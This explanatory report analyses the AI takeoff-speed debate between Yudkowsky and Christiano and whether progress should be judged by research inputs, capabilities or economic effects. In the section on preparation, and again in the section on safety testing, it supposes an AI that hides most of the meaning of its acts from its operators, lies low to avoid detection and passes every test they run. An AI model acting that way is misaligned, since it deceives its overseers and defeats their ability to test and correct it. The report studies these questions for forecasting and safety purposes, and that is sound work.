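# Judging whether AI progress is discontinuous: measuring the work that goes into AI or the effects that come out

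## The dispute and the chain from research to effects

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. They have argued since at least 2008 about whether takeoff will involve a discontinuity, meaning a jump in some measure of progress much larger than expected from the earlier trend. Much of the argument depends on which measure to use, because the same event can be smooth on one measure and abrupt on another.

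The first nuclear pile to go critical is an example. A pile is a simple reactor, and its behaviour depends on its multiplication factor, the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, raised the case in a written exchange with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He says there was an almost critical pile one hour before the pile in a squash court at the University of Chicago went critical.

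With a multiplication factor of k, a starting batch of N fissions becomes N × kⁿ after n generations. After a thousand generations, a thousand fissions shrink to about 368 at k = 0.999 and grow to about 2,717 at k = 1.001. After ten thousand generations, the first pile's reaction has practically stopped, while the second pile's has grown to about 22 million fissions. The difference of a fifth of one percent in k looks like a small improvement on a plot of k, but a plot of power output shows a change from a reaction that dies out to one that sustains itself.

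### The two views

Yudkowsky's first opponent was the economist Robin Hanson, who debated him on a blog in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a change like the Industrial Revolution, spread over decades, while Yudkowsky expected one that would take between a few hours and a few years. Christiano argued the gradualist side in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky answered it section by section in the 2021 transcript, and the two continued the debate in another conversation, Christiano and Yudkowsky, published in 2022.

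Christiano argues that a worse version of a thing is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as big an impact, so slightly weaker AI should transform the world before very powerful AI arrives. He also argues that many people will work in a field if it is worth a lot of money, and he would be surprised to see giant jumps where many people are already making steady progress. The historical record mostly supports him. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's) finds that discontinuities in an ongoing progress curve seem quite rare. But AI Impacts deals separately with metrics that rise above zero for the first time, and some of Yudkowsky's favourite cases, such as the first aeroplane that flew, are arguably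 of that kind. Christiano calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his rule.

Yudkowsky accepts most of what Christiano says about designs. He expects that, whatever happens, someone will be able to find precursors in the development history. But he denies that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the impact. He points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the planet.

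Christiano thinks the chimpanzee comparison is the best argument against his view, but still finds it weak. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a large gain there could lie unused for a long time, whereas AI developers will be selecting for usefulness throughout. Yudkowsky replies that the comparison is evidence about what designs are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for, because a small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain produced very general ability.

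The 2022 conversation traced the disagreement to a narrower question, whether the line of research behind transformative AI will be in the crowded mainstream. Christiano agreed that his view depends on this, and on that research having far more investment than language models had in 2021. Yudkowsky thinks it could just as well begin as an odd prototype outside the mainstream, like the Wright brothers' Flyer, which was a small part of all spending on travelling machines. Debate over this question continued after the technology changed. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1*, a later essay in the same debate, argues that even a wholly new kind of AI would take a while to pass through the human range, and that someone would first get it working on a very large computing cluster.

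Both men's positions are less extreme than their labels suggest. Christiano gives fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on its trend right up to the end, so a calm economy would not be evidence against his view. Both expect very rapid change once AI is far beyond human ability, but they disagree about what happens before then.

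### Why it matters for preparation

If powerful AI comes after a series of weaker but impressive systems, people will notice that something enormous is under way before the danger peaks. Astral Codex Ten argues that researchers could then test systems slightly below human level and governments would have time to get involved, although control would be spread across many competing actors and hard for any of them to exercise. If powerful AI arrived suddenly, researchers would have to work out alignment (how to make an AI system pursue the aims its builders intend) in advance, without trial and error, and whoever built the first such system might have sole control. *Continuity Assumptions* similarly argues that if there is a sharp boundary between weak and strong systems, trends and safety techniques learned from weak systems usually fail for strong ones.

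Gradual progress in ability does not guarantee a warning, though. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95 percent of the meaning of its acts from its operators, perhaps two hours before another can hide all of it. The weaker system has good reason to do nothing, since the operators would catch it. The two systems would behave completely differently despite their similar abilities, so tests on the weaker one could be reassuring. He also doubts that people act on the warnings they do get. Covid was a fairly smooth and predictable process, he argues, but governments did not rush to build more vaccine factories. The Covid example is more about politics than about whether change is gradual, and a gradualist could accept it without changing their position.

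### From inputs to effects

In the 2021 transcript, Yudkowsky describes progress as a conversion from technology to cognition to impact, and says it is not usually smooth. Splitting this chain into smaller steps helps with measurement. An AI coding assistant, the everyday product that he and Christiano kept returning to, goes through every step.

| Stage | In a coding assistant | Something to measure |
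|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Engineers' thinking, computation, a large stock of existing code | Research hours, spending, processor time |
| Design | The trained model and the methods behind it | Computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance |
| Capability | How well the model writes code in general | Share of benchmark problems solved |
| Task performance | What it gets done on a real job | Hours a programmer saves |
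| Effects | What follows from its use | Revenue, software shipped, economic output |

In September 2021 the newest such assistant was OpenAI's Codex, and the two men disagreed about whether it was a jump. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level, and he doubted that the previous assistant could have coded a simple asteroid game, even in a rigged demonstration. Christiano agreed that the demonstration was radically better, but he thought Codex was still almost useless in practice and that the models behind it were improving steadily with scale. He guessed that Codex's value would start below $10 million a year and then double every year.

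Most of these claims are compatible. In the same month, Codex could be one more point on a smooth curve at the design stage, a leap in what a demonstration could show, and close to nothing in revenue. The leap also looked larger because Yudkowsky compared Codex with earlier assistants that companies had *deployed*, not with earlier prototypes inside OpenAI. Christiano expected usefulness to rise smoothly, and the size of each visible step to depend on more or less arbitrary decisions about when to release something.

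A step can appear or disappear at any link in the chain. Yudkowsky's example of one appearing is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. By his account, its design contained little that was new, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. Vaccines show how a step can disappear. If researchers can already design a vaccine in a day but approval takes years, an AI that designs one in an hour changes almost nothing for patients.

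### Two senses of "cognitive work"

Below, "cognitive work" means the thinking that goes into making an AI system, that is, the research, design and engineering, whether people or machines do it. The phrase could also describe the thinking that a finished system does for its users, such as when an assistant writes code or AlphaGo chooses a move, but this report covers what a running system does under capability and task performance.

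Research effort and the capabilities it produces can grow at very different rates. A few months of ordinary engineering may yield a system that reasons far better than the last one, or hardly better at all. Evidence that research effort grew smoothly is therefore weak evidence about how capabilities grew.

Once AI systems do AI research, the two kinds of thinking merge, because some of the output becomes an input to further research. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson includes this feedback by modelling the cognitive labour that systems do before they reach AGI, and finds that it shortens timelines. Christiano's marker for the same process is an AI that makes people and AI together twice as good at further AI progress. He suggested that the next doubling might then take six months and the one after it three. Yudkowsky asked whether a narrow program would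 count if it helped lay out a chip and so halved the time a research paper takes. Christiano said it would count only if the whole field moved twice as fast, with all the real bottlenecks included. He added that his prediction would have been wrong if a human gatekeeper permanently held up the pace.

The nuclear pile appeals to Yudkowsky because of this feedback. Christiano had argued that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it, and Yudkowsky answered by pointing to the gap between 0.999 and 1.001 in the pile. Christiano replies that AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, so the pace just after the crossover should resemble the pace just before. He asks why AI would overtake them only once it could double its ability in ten seconds, rather than earlier, when doubling took a year. The argument is good as long as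 people put AI to work on research as soon as it is good enough. Christiano concedes that if they refuse, or cannot for some unrelated reason, and later change course, a hard takeoff becomes very likely.

### Discontinuous, accelerating and fast

Suppose an index of AI ability has risen by 10 points a year for a decade. Then one new system adds 50 points at once, and afterwards the index goes back to rising by 10 points a year. That jump is a discontinuity, equal to five years of progress at the earlier rate. If the index instead starts to rise by a steady 20 points a year, with no single large step, its slope has changed. An index that had always risen by 20 points a year would show fast progress, but neither a discontinuity nor a change in slope.

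Growth can also keep speeding up without departing from a single pattern. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, where a quantity follows C/(T − t) as the time t approaches some date T, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next 6 and the next 3, the infinite series adds up to 24 months, so the quantity passes every finite level within two years without ever jumping. No real quantity does this indefinitely, because something runs short. Christiano sees AI as a further, faster stage of hyperbolic growth that is already under way. In a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he calls this a further increase in rate and "not a discontinuity (or even a discontinuity in rate)". The same essay notes that world output over the past 10,000 years fits a hyperbola, although the Industrial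 Revolution seems sudden on a scale of millennia.

A continuous takeoff may still be alarmingly fast. Davidson estimates that, if AGI arrives by 2100, there is about a 50 percent chance that less than three years will pass between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

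The usual labels obscure some of this. Christiano uses "slow takeoff" to mean that AI will have large effects *sooner*, before superintelligence is within reach. Yudkowsky objected that people who hold the slow view usually expect those effects later. Both can be right, since Christiano dates the effects relative to superintelligence and Yudkowsky counts from the present. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, distinguishes takeoff speed from timelines, meaning how long advanced AI will take to arrive, and lists speed and continuity as separate factors.

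### The choices a judge has to make

Judging whether AI progress is discontinuous first requires making several choices, and their order matters because each one limits the next.

1. Which stage to measure, from research inputs through to effects on the world.
2. What to plot it against. Christiano attributes AlphaGo's jump to the move from lone programmers to a large laboratory, which shows up as a break against calendar time and may not against effort.
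3. Which scale to use, and where on it to put a cutoff such as a pass mark.
4. Which earlier trend to extend, and how many years of progress at that rate the new result is worth.
5. How to word the criterion before the results come in, as Christiano tried to do with a test based on how fast world output doubles.

Once these are fixed, someone judging AI progress can examine the results from 2024 to 2026, and then consider what people who have to prepare would learn from hearing that progress called "discontinuous".

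## Choosing which stage to measure

The choice of stage matters because a gain at one stage may not produce a proportional gain at the next. If it always did, 10% more research would give 10% more ability and 10% more economic output. A jump at one stage would then appear at all the others, and a forecaster could measure any of them. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about how much the proportions change between stages.

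### The inference in dispute

Christiano's basic argument in *Takeoff speeds* is that a slightly worse AI will come first and have almost as big an impact. Yudkowsky thinks this skips several steps. Written out in full, the argument he attacks is:

1. Earlier systems will contain most of the technology in the first incredibly intelligent AI.
2. A system with most of the technology has most of the ability.
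3. A system with most of the ability has a sizeable share of the impact.
4. Therefore AI will have a sizeable share of its impact before the first incredibly intelligent AI exists.

Christiano might not accept this as a statement of his view, because "slightly worse" is ambiguous. If it means having slightly less of the technology, almost everyone agrees that such systems will come first, but they may not do much. If it means being slightly less useful, then more or less by definition such systems would do almost as much as the better ones, but it has to be shown that they will come first. Christiano means the second sense, and he argues separately for expecting such systems first, based on what AI developers are trying to improve.

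The length of the gap also needs an argument. Yudkowsky complains that Christiano's essay treats "before" as "five years before", though five days would also satisfy the premise. He thinks an AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come a month, or possibly an hour, before one that is great at it. A laboratory could easily run more tests in a month, but most governments could not pass a law in that time.

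### Yudkowsky's case against it

Yudkowsky's general complaint is that people looking back can always find some step that was continuous. He said in 2021 that people might one day describe GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator at the time, as the precursor of whatever came next, even though it was not transforming society. If people can find a smooth quantity behind every event, however sudden, then finding one is little evidence of whether the event was sudden for the people it affected.

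He then looks for breaks in the chain, the first of which is between technology and ability. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he argues that a precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95 percent of the later system's intelligence, because that depends on how the parts combine. If each of twenty parts contributes 5 percent, a machine with nineteen of them is nearly as good as the finished one, but if the machine needs every part, it won't work with only nineteen. A steam locomotive without its pistons, for example, can't move under its own power.

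The history of the steam engine fits Christiano's view better, though. The first engines were wasteful pumps, and inventors from Savery to Newcomen to Watt made them much more efficient before anyone built one that could haul its own weight. Taking a part out of a finished machine is therefore a poor way to learn what its predecessors were like, because engineers design the predecessors to do something useful with the parts they have.

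The other break is between ability and effects. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, foreshadowed AlphaFold 2, but by Yudkowsky's account only the second was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding those shapes. He expects the technology behind AGI to be able to drive cars, but not to put self-driving cars on the road unless it can also persuade the officials who decide whether to allow them. Similarly, he argues that if someone had flown a small plane into a building a year before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and killed a hundred people, the world would not have reacted in proportion.

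Yudkowsky's business examples are weaker. He asks where to find the earlier company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value, and he asks the same about Bitcoin. In both markets the leader takes most of the customers, so a firm's share mainly reflects its rank among its rivals. Sales by all online shops, or payments by all electronic means, could rise smoothly while one company went from nothing to dominance. AI Impacts similarly expects the miles people get per dollar to be jumpier for one brand of scooter than for all scooters, and jumpier for all scooters than for all transport. Yudkowsky partly concedes this. He says that whole industries do sometimes make money on the way to their most advanced technology, and that someone might sell a superhuman translator for six months before the world ends, but he doesn't think this would save anyone.

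He calls the inference "massively invalid", and logically he is right, because a single case where the premises hold and the conclusion fails makes an inference invalid. He says his scenarios are meant only to supply such cases. But forecasters often use rules that sometimes fail. They need to know how often this one fails and how closely the failures resemble AI, which they can't learn from a handful of striking examples.

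### Christiano's case for it

In a group discussion with Ngo and colleagues later in September 2021, Christiano began his defence with two beliefs about effort. The first is that it generally takes a lot of work to make something valuable, which he considers a strong regularity of technology. The second is that more people do the work where the returns are bigger, which he considers a slightly weaker regularity of society. When many people have already searched an area, they have found the easy gains, so the next improvement tends to be small compared with what is already there.

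This is a prediction about the quantities people are trying to improve. Christiano says that a technology's features change rapidly all the time when nobody is optimising them. A phone's weight might double between two models if no buyer cared about it, but its battery life should change more slowly because every manufacturer is working on it. He expects AI's usefulness to improve gradually because developers will be working on it.

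AI Impacts goes further and suggests that effects may be *smoother* than technical measures. Suppose guns can fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and a gun that fired them at just over 500 would be a hundred times more useful than one just under. Manufacturers would then keep spending to reach 500 until the better gun cost nearly a hundred times as much to make. When it arrives, bullet speed jumps, but the value a buyer gets per dollar hardly changes because the better gun also costs much more.

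AI Impacts describes this as a theoretical argument and does not know how well the evidence supports it. The argument requires manufacturers to know about the threshold, since they would not spend heavily to reach a speed that looked no better than the speeds below it. It also works well for prices and profits but much less well for shifts of power, because value for money is only one kind of effect. An army that paid a fair price for the only fast guns in the world could still defeat its neighbours, who would experience that as a jump.

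Yudkowsky accepts that it often takes a lot of work to do things, but he says Christiano's argument requires more. The work would have to cost something like $100 billion, several parties would have to spend $10 billion first, and $10 billion would have to buy a lot of the benefit because there are no large thresholds. In Yudkowsky's experience, a project may need 20 or even 200 people, but core research teams often stop getting better beyond about 50. He also asks for a concrete picture of the intermediate AI. It would have to be general enough to double the world economy in four years but not general enough to improve itself, and nobody could build anything better in that time.

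Yudkowsky also gives the example of Steve Jobs, who he says could not find anyone 90 percent as good as himself to take over Apple, though he could offer almost unlimited money and choose from billions of people. Yudkowsky had hoped that his writings would produce successors more talented than he was, and he considers that a failure. If gradualism fails for people, who are all built to nearly the same design, he sees no reason to trust it for AI projects.

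Christiano answers that the obvious comparison for future AI is past technology, including the many AI benchmarks. He says almost every year is boring for most technologies, and that Yudkowsky must be assuming this too, or batteries and solar panels would keep surprising him. Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in the discussion, explains Jobs differently. He says Jobs was extreme on several traits at once, and each added trait makes such people much rarer. Large markets then magnify small differences in ability into large differences in wealth. Shulman's data suggest that leaders in technology are usually only months to a few years ahead of their followers.

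### Humans and chimpanzees

The human case is the best test of the inference because the difference in impact is so large. Everyone agrees that the design changed little compared with the effects, but they disagree about what happened between the change in design and its effects, and whether it would happen again when people build the minds.

Christiano's explanation is that evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction. AI Impacts adds that it is quite unclear whether humans are disproportionately better at either than earlier hominids. If Christiano is right, success at survival and reproduction may have risen smoothly while science and technology, which evolution was not optimising, advanced sharply. Someone who bred for human-like success from the start could then have produced a useful animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain, though it would have been somewhat worse than a person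 at human tasks.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits this explanation into two claims. The first is that humans would have advanced far more smoothly if evolution had favoured the ability to build up culture from the start. The second is that people, unlike evolution, will continually optimise for whatever makes their AI systems more capable. The second claim could fail even if the first is true. If a few simple changes would have made chimpanzees far better at learning from each other, developers could also overlook a comparably simple change to an AI for years, and then see a jump in capability when someone tried it. One reply to the essay is that such changes probably existed for chimpanzees, but that this doesn't settle the question. On this view, evolution passed them over because culture does little for an animal's fitness in the short run, whereas people building AI have every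 reason to look for them.

Yudkowsky answers that a small addition to a brain can make it very general. His evidence is that natural selection adds genes slowly and few separate humans from chimpanzees, yet the human brain can handle nuclear physics, metallurgy and many other subjects our ancestors never encountered. He grants that the curve should look "at least somewhat different" when people optimise for generality on purpose, and that the systems of 2021 were already more general, though shallower, than an animal at a similar stage.

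His argument that such a design exists is persuasive, but we can infer less from it about when developers will find one or how useful their systems will be by then. If AI is already doing a large part of the world's work when someone finds it, the step will be smaller relative to what AI already does.

An earlier paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), uses the fossil record differently. It argues that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in ability did not require exponentially more selection. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. The argument is evidence that progress in ability need not slow down as brains get better, but not that ability jumped, since steady selection could have produced steady improvement that only later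 began to have very large effects.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, summarised the two sides during the group discussion. On the view he calls catastrophist, evolution was gradually improving hominid brains when it suddenly hit on the core of general reasoning, which took hominids from classifying bananas to building spaceships. On the gradualist view, brains only reached a threshold at which culture could accumulate, and the spaceships were really a product of that culture.

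The jump comes at a different stage in each account. If hominids suddenly became able to reason, capability itself jumped, and someone testing individuals would have seen it. If culture began to accumulate, individuals could have improved smoothly, and the jump appeared later in what their descendants achieved together. In that case, a test of one early human, alone and without teachers, might have shown nothing unusual.

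The cultural account has difficulties too. General reasoning and the ability to support a culture seem to have appeared at about the same time, and if only one of them mattered, that coincidence needs explaining. Some scientists and inventors have also achieved far more than others with access to the same culture, which suggests that individual reasoning matters a good deal.

If the cultural account is right, the comparison with AI is weaker. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* disputes a later version of the argument, in which evolution, a slow process, produced the much faster process of human learning, and AI training will also produce a much faster process. Genes pass on very little of what an animal learns. Once humans could pass knowledge on in other ways, they escaped a limit that had held back every earlier species. AI training has no clear equivalent of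 that limit, and developers already train their systems on a large part of what human culture has written down, so AI may not be able to repeat that particular jump.

Tallinn thought the sides might make progress by asking how "thick" culture is, where culture means the whole fabric of society, including power structures and the division of labour. The question is whether AGI would quickly stop depending on human society and deal with the physical world directly, or whether human society would remain its main environment for at least a decade. If AI has to work through companies, courts and customers, its effects will come at roughly their pace, even if its abilities jump.

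Christiano's third description of the human case is a race between self-improvement and evolution. He thinks humans were able to improve themselves over a few hundred thousand years, roughly the time evolution took to make a meaningful improvement to their brains. If they had been slower, a smarter successor would have overtaken them, and a dumber predecessor would have got there first if they had been faster. He says that GPT-3 could also improve itself with very little engineering effort, but far more slowly than humans did, and that in practice its computers would break before it learned to repair them. On this account, humans passed the point where self-improvement became faster than evolution, rather than a special threshold in the mind.

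The human case refutes the inference as a general rule, since a small change in design had an enormous effect. But it is only one case, and people still disagree about what happened to individual ability between the change in design and its effect. A forecaster who relies on it should be fairly confident that jumps in effects are possible and much less confident that one is coming in AI.

### Whether physics "cares" about impact

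Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, raised a more basic objection in the discussion published by Christiano and colleagues. Gradualists say that new things first appear on a small scale, as poor prototypes. Bensinger agreed that the first AGI will be poor compared with later ones. But he saw no reason for it to be unimpressive compared with the AI before it, because "physics doesn't know what 'impact' is" and a prototype's impact depends on how it works.

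He asks what someone should have concluded in 1800 if an alien had announced that new physics would one day produce bombs able to destroy a city. They would have had to estimate the bombs' power from the physics, because the history of boats and buildings would hardly have helped. Similarly, he thinks anyone estimating the impact of the first AI that can do hard science as well as people should think about scientific reasoning, and spend little or no time on the first steam engine or telescope.

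Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that a person who lacks the details still needs a starting point. If one technology in twenty had brought a large sudden change, he would start by giving a new technology about a 5 percent chance of doing so, and adjust as he learned more. He compares this to estimating the chance that a woman keeps a fake skeleton in her home. Someone who knows nothing about her should put it below 10 percent, then raise it a little on learning that she loves Halloween, or a lot on learning that she runs a haunted house every year. Shah accepts that "totally new physics" would justify a large increase in the estimate for a bomb. He sees nothing comparable in AI, and he asks why human-level intelligence should be more of a turning point than the first bridge longer than ten metres.

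Bensinger answers that he is starting from humans, who exist and have already taken over the world once, and isn't appealing to unknown physics. He says a person who walks into a bookshop doesn't worry that most shops sell no books. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, worried that if he gave a jump more than a 5 percent chance because it depended on physical facts he didn't know, he would have to give as high a chance to countless startups that promise to revolutionise their industries. As far as he knew, the investor Peter Thiel's many bets on ambitious physical technologies had not come close to their original visions.

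Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, partly agreed with each side. He found it fairly convincing that facts about physics are weak evidence about intelligence. But he also thought that great leaps of insight have historically been rare, and that people often overestimate how much a new technology differs from an old one. Bensinger thought neither historical point helped much, because the rarity of insight does not indicate how large the explosion will be.

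Shah ended up agreeing with that reply. The remaining disagreement was whether AGI involves something comparable to new physics, and Shah guessed that it does not. Nate Soares, who was then running Yudkowsky's institute, explained the same disagreement by comparing AI to aeroplanes. In his comparison, Christiano thinks the equivalent of the Wright brothers' Flyer was AlexNet, the image-recognition system of 2012, and the field is now in the long slog towards a commercial airliner. Yudkowsky thinks large insights are still missing and AI has not yet had its equivalent of the Flyer.

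Bensinger's point is strongest at the capability stage. Once a design is fixed, what it can do depends on how it works, and a low base rate for sudden technologies doesn't limit that. Effects also depend on people, who care about impact. Investors fund promising work before it is profitable, competitors copy it, and regulators delay it. Christiano's argument is about what those people do, so it doesn't require a physical law that keeps prototypes weak. The two arguments conflict only when someone finds a design so cheap and unexpected that nobody had reason to invest in the steps before it.

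### Where a field begins and ends

Christiano expects small steps in crowded fields and allows for large ones in uncrowded fields. A commenter on one of his conversations with Yudkowsky objected that this prediction depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. In the Wright brothers' time, hardly anyone was working on heavier-than-air flight, but many people were working on flight if balloons and airships count. If a small group created powerful AI with some "Technology X", a defender of Christiano could say afterwards that the field of Technology X had been uncrowded, so no outcome would count as evidence against his view.

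Christiano replied by defining the field by what people want. If something is obviously very valuable, many people will try to achieve it by many different methods, and all those methods belong to the field. A new method usually starts out worse than the old one and needs work to catch up. In a large field, people notice the new method and invest in it well before it catches up, so a forecaster can track the progress of both and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. To count as a discontinuity by this standard, Technology X would have to beat everything else people were using for the same purpose before anyone had taken much notice of it.

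This is a good answer to the charge that the rule can't fail, but it leaves two problems. First, averaging over a broad field can hide the event that matters most. The project that built the atomic bomb might be a modest jump in military technology as a whole, yet it changed the world. Second, the cause may run the other way, with fields becoming crowded because they offer many small improvements that ordinary researchers can find and sell. In that case, crowding in AI shows what kind of progress has been available so far, but is little evidence of whether a large step remains to be found.

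Choosing how to define a field partly means choosing which stage to measure. Defining it by a method, such as neural networks, places it at the design stage, while defining it by a purpose, such as translating documents or making money, places it at the stage of task performance or effects. Two people who both say "AI is a crowded field" may have different stages in mind, and they will only find out if each states what they are measuring and where the field's boundary lies before the result comes in.

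### What each stage is good for

A laboratory has to buy chips, hire researchers and set aside a budget before it has a system to test, so a government that wants early notice of a large project should look at these inputs. But it is hard to know what the inputs will produce, and Yudkowsky's 2013 account of the Chicago pile shows why this matters. The physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated that the pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks, so his team kept neutron-absorbing rods in place as they added the 57th. On 2 December 1942 they began pulling the last rod out, six inches at a time. Each time, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the count would not level off. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, before they shut the pile down.

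Someone who watched only the neutron count would have seen one reassuring plateau after another. Fermi could rely on the bricks and the rod because he had a theory of how they would change the reaction. The margin was also small. The neutron count doubled slowly only because a few neutrons came out with a delay. Without that delay, the same multiplication factor would have doubled the count every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky argues that nobody understands thinking well enough to make a calculation like Fermi's. People can therefore tell from AI spending that something large is under way, but not at what level of spending AI's behaviour will change. Someone who tracks only spending can also completely miss a cheap idea from a small team.

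Capability is the stage to measure for safety testing, because a tester needs to know what a system could do before anyone gives it the chance, and a system that has never been on sale has no revenue to examine. Yudkowsky expects prototypes to be much more advanced than anything on the market, so tests of released products alone could come too late. An average score is not enough either, because a system's skills can be uneven. AI Impacts describes how a self-driving car that is finally safe enough in all conditions might by then be far better than people at noticing bicycles, because its weakest skill kept it off the road. A laboratory that waits for an AI to match people at everything would likewise find it far ahead of them at some things, including some that could be dangerous. A system with a reason to hide its abilities, like the one Yudkowsky imagines, could also do well on every test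 its operators thought to run.

When people ask whether AI will change their lives, most mean its effects. A worker loses a job when an employer buys a system and reorganises around it, and a labour ministry that wants to know how many people need help has to count jobs, because benchmark scores don't measure job losses. But some effects can grow quickly while others don't. In 2021 Christiano expected that, before any takeoff, investors would bid up AI companies and put perhaps trillions of dollars into research, while steel production stayed flat or even fell. Yudkowsky pointed out that Tesla and Bitcoin had already soared in value without much effect on housing or steel. A finance ministry, a steelworker and an AI investor could therefore reasonably disagree about whether anything sudden had happened in a given year.

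Effects also arrive late. Yudkowsky thinks law and bureaucracy limit growth more than technology does. If governments won't let people build houses, he says, they won't let AI build them either. World output could then keep growing at its usual rate while AI systems became dangerous, and people might lose the ability to change course before the effects showed up in any economic statistic. Such statistics are of little use to someone mainly worried about an irreversible event, because they would change only after it happened.

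### Whether the choice is arbitrary

The choice of measure doesn't change what will happen or, as Yudkowsky writes in the 2013 paper, "Choice of definitions has no power to affect physical reality." For example, he considers defining self-improvement as an increase in a program's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would produce it. In an isolated, deterministic program, this can grow only with the logarithm of time, so self-improvement in this sense is provably extremely slow. But the proof doesn't rule out a program rewriting its own code and inventing powerful technology, because that doesn't require its complexity to rise. Similarly, someone who calls a takeoff continuous because research hours rose smoothly hasn't shown how much warning anyone else will get.

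Which stage to measure depends on the decision the measurement will inform. A measure is worth watching if a different reading would change that decision and the reading comes early enough to act on. A laboratory deciding whether to let an AI system run without supervision needs to measure that system's capability before running it. A central bank setting interest rates can use output and employment, because it can correct a mistaken rate a few weeks later.

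Many decisions are harder, because the stage that matters changes too late to act on. Suppose a labour ministry needs two years to set up a retraining scheme. If it waits until jobs disappear, the scheme will start two years late, so it has to watch what AI systems can do and estimate how soon employers will use them. That estimate depends on how ability turns into effects, which Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about. The ministry could base it on past technologies, as Christiano would, and check each year whether the relation still holds. If Yudkowsky is right, the relation could pass every yearly check and then fail without warning.

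## Choosing what to plot progress against: calendar time or effort

Once forecasters have chosen a stage to measure, most plot their measurements against the date. They can instead plot AI's abilities against what developers put in to get them, such as computation, research effort and data. The two graphs have the same shape if developers put in the same amount every year, but they can look very different if developers put in more each year or AI systems start doing the research.

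### DeepMind's assumption

Google DeepMind bases part of its safety planning on an assumption about AI progress plotted against inputs. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this assumption "approximate continuity". They expect general AI capabilities to rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs.

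They make no such claim about calendar time. They think AI systems could plausibly automate research and set off a runaway feedback loop, in which case capabilities might increase enormously in a short time without violating the assumption.

The word "approximate" allows some surprises. Shah and colleagues can accept a sudden improvement if it does not take a model from completely incapable of a task to reliably capable of it in a single jump. The harms they worry about most require a system to carry out complex plans, and an unreliable system would usually fail at those. Surprises must also not be too frequent, because a laboratory can mount an emergency effort now and then but not after every new model. Finally, they must not be too general. A model that suddenly improves at one skill will probably still be limited on real jobs by its other skills, but a model that suddenly improved at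 everything would not have that limit.

Only the condition on size comes close to having a number, since the paper elsewhere describes the most worrying kind of jump as one from guessing to more than 90 percent correct. How many surprises are too many, and how many skills may improve together, are matters of judgement.

The laboratory can then test its safety methods on the models it has, correct them, and prepare for the next few steps of scaling rather than for arbitrarily powerful systems. The paper acknowledges that this approach would fail if AI went in one step from a chatbot to a system that made all human work obsolete, because someone would almost certainly have overlooked a major problem.

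Their main argument resembles Christiano's point about crowded fields but adds a mechanism. When thousands of researchers work on something, they divide it into many smaller problems. If a system needs solutions to all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If progress on one can make up for a lack of progress on another, total progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, which varies less than any one of them. The authors also cite the fairly smooth rise of broad benchmark scores with computation, though that evidence depends on the choice of scale.

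They allow for exceptions. A new paradigm could bring new problems and a different rate of progress, which would force them to rethink the whole approach. A jump could also come from a new way of getting more out of a finished model, such as by giving it better tools or prompts. If someone outside the laboratory discovered a method that worked on models already in use, people everywhere would suddenly have abilities that nobody had tested for safety. Because this would take hardly any extra computation or research, progress would also jump when plotted against inputs.

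The two graphs differ most when AI automates research. Shah and colleagues see a significant chance of "a large discontinuous jump with respect to time" if AI systems become expert at machine-learning research. But they say a surge in research effort, mostly by machines, would cause the jump, so their assumption would still hold.

### The same growth on two axes

A small model shows how this can happen. The paper borrows it from the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to describe how ideas accumulate:

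(1/A) dA/dt = θA^(−β)I^λ

A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much a system can do with a given amount of computation. The left side is the proportional growth rate of A. I is the research input at a given moment, and θ sets the overall pace. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers working at once achieve less than twice as much, because they get in each other's way and duplicate work. If β is positive, improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

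Multiplying both sides by A^β gives A^(β−1) dA/dt = θI^λ. Integrating over time then gives

A^β/β = θS + constant

where S is accumulated effort, the integral of I^λ. The date has dropped out. A thousand people might supply a given S over a decade and a fleet of AI systems might supply it in a week, but A ends up the same. On a graph against effort, the curve is smooth however wildly I varies.

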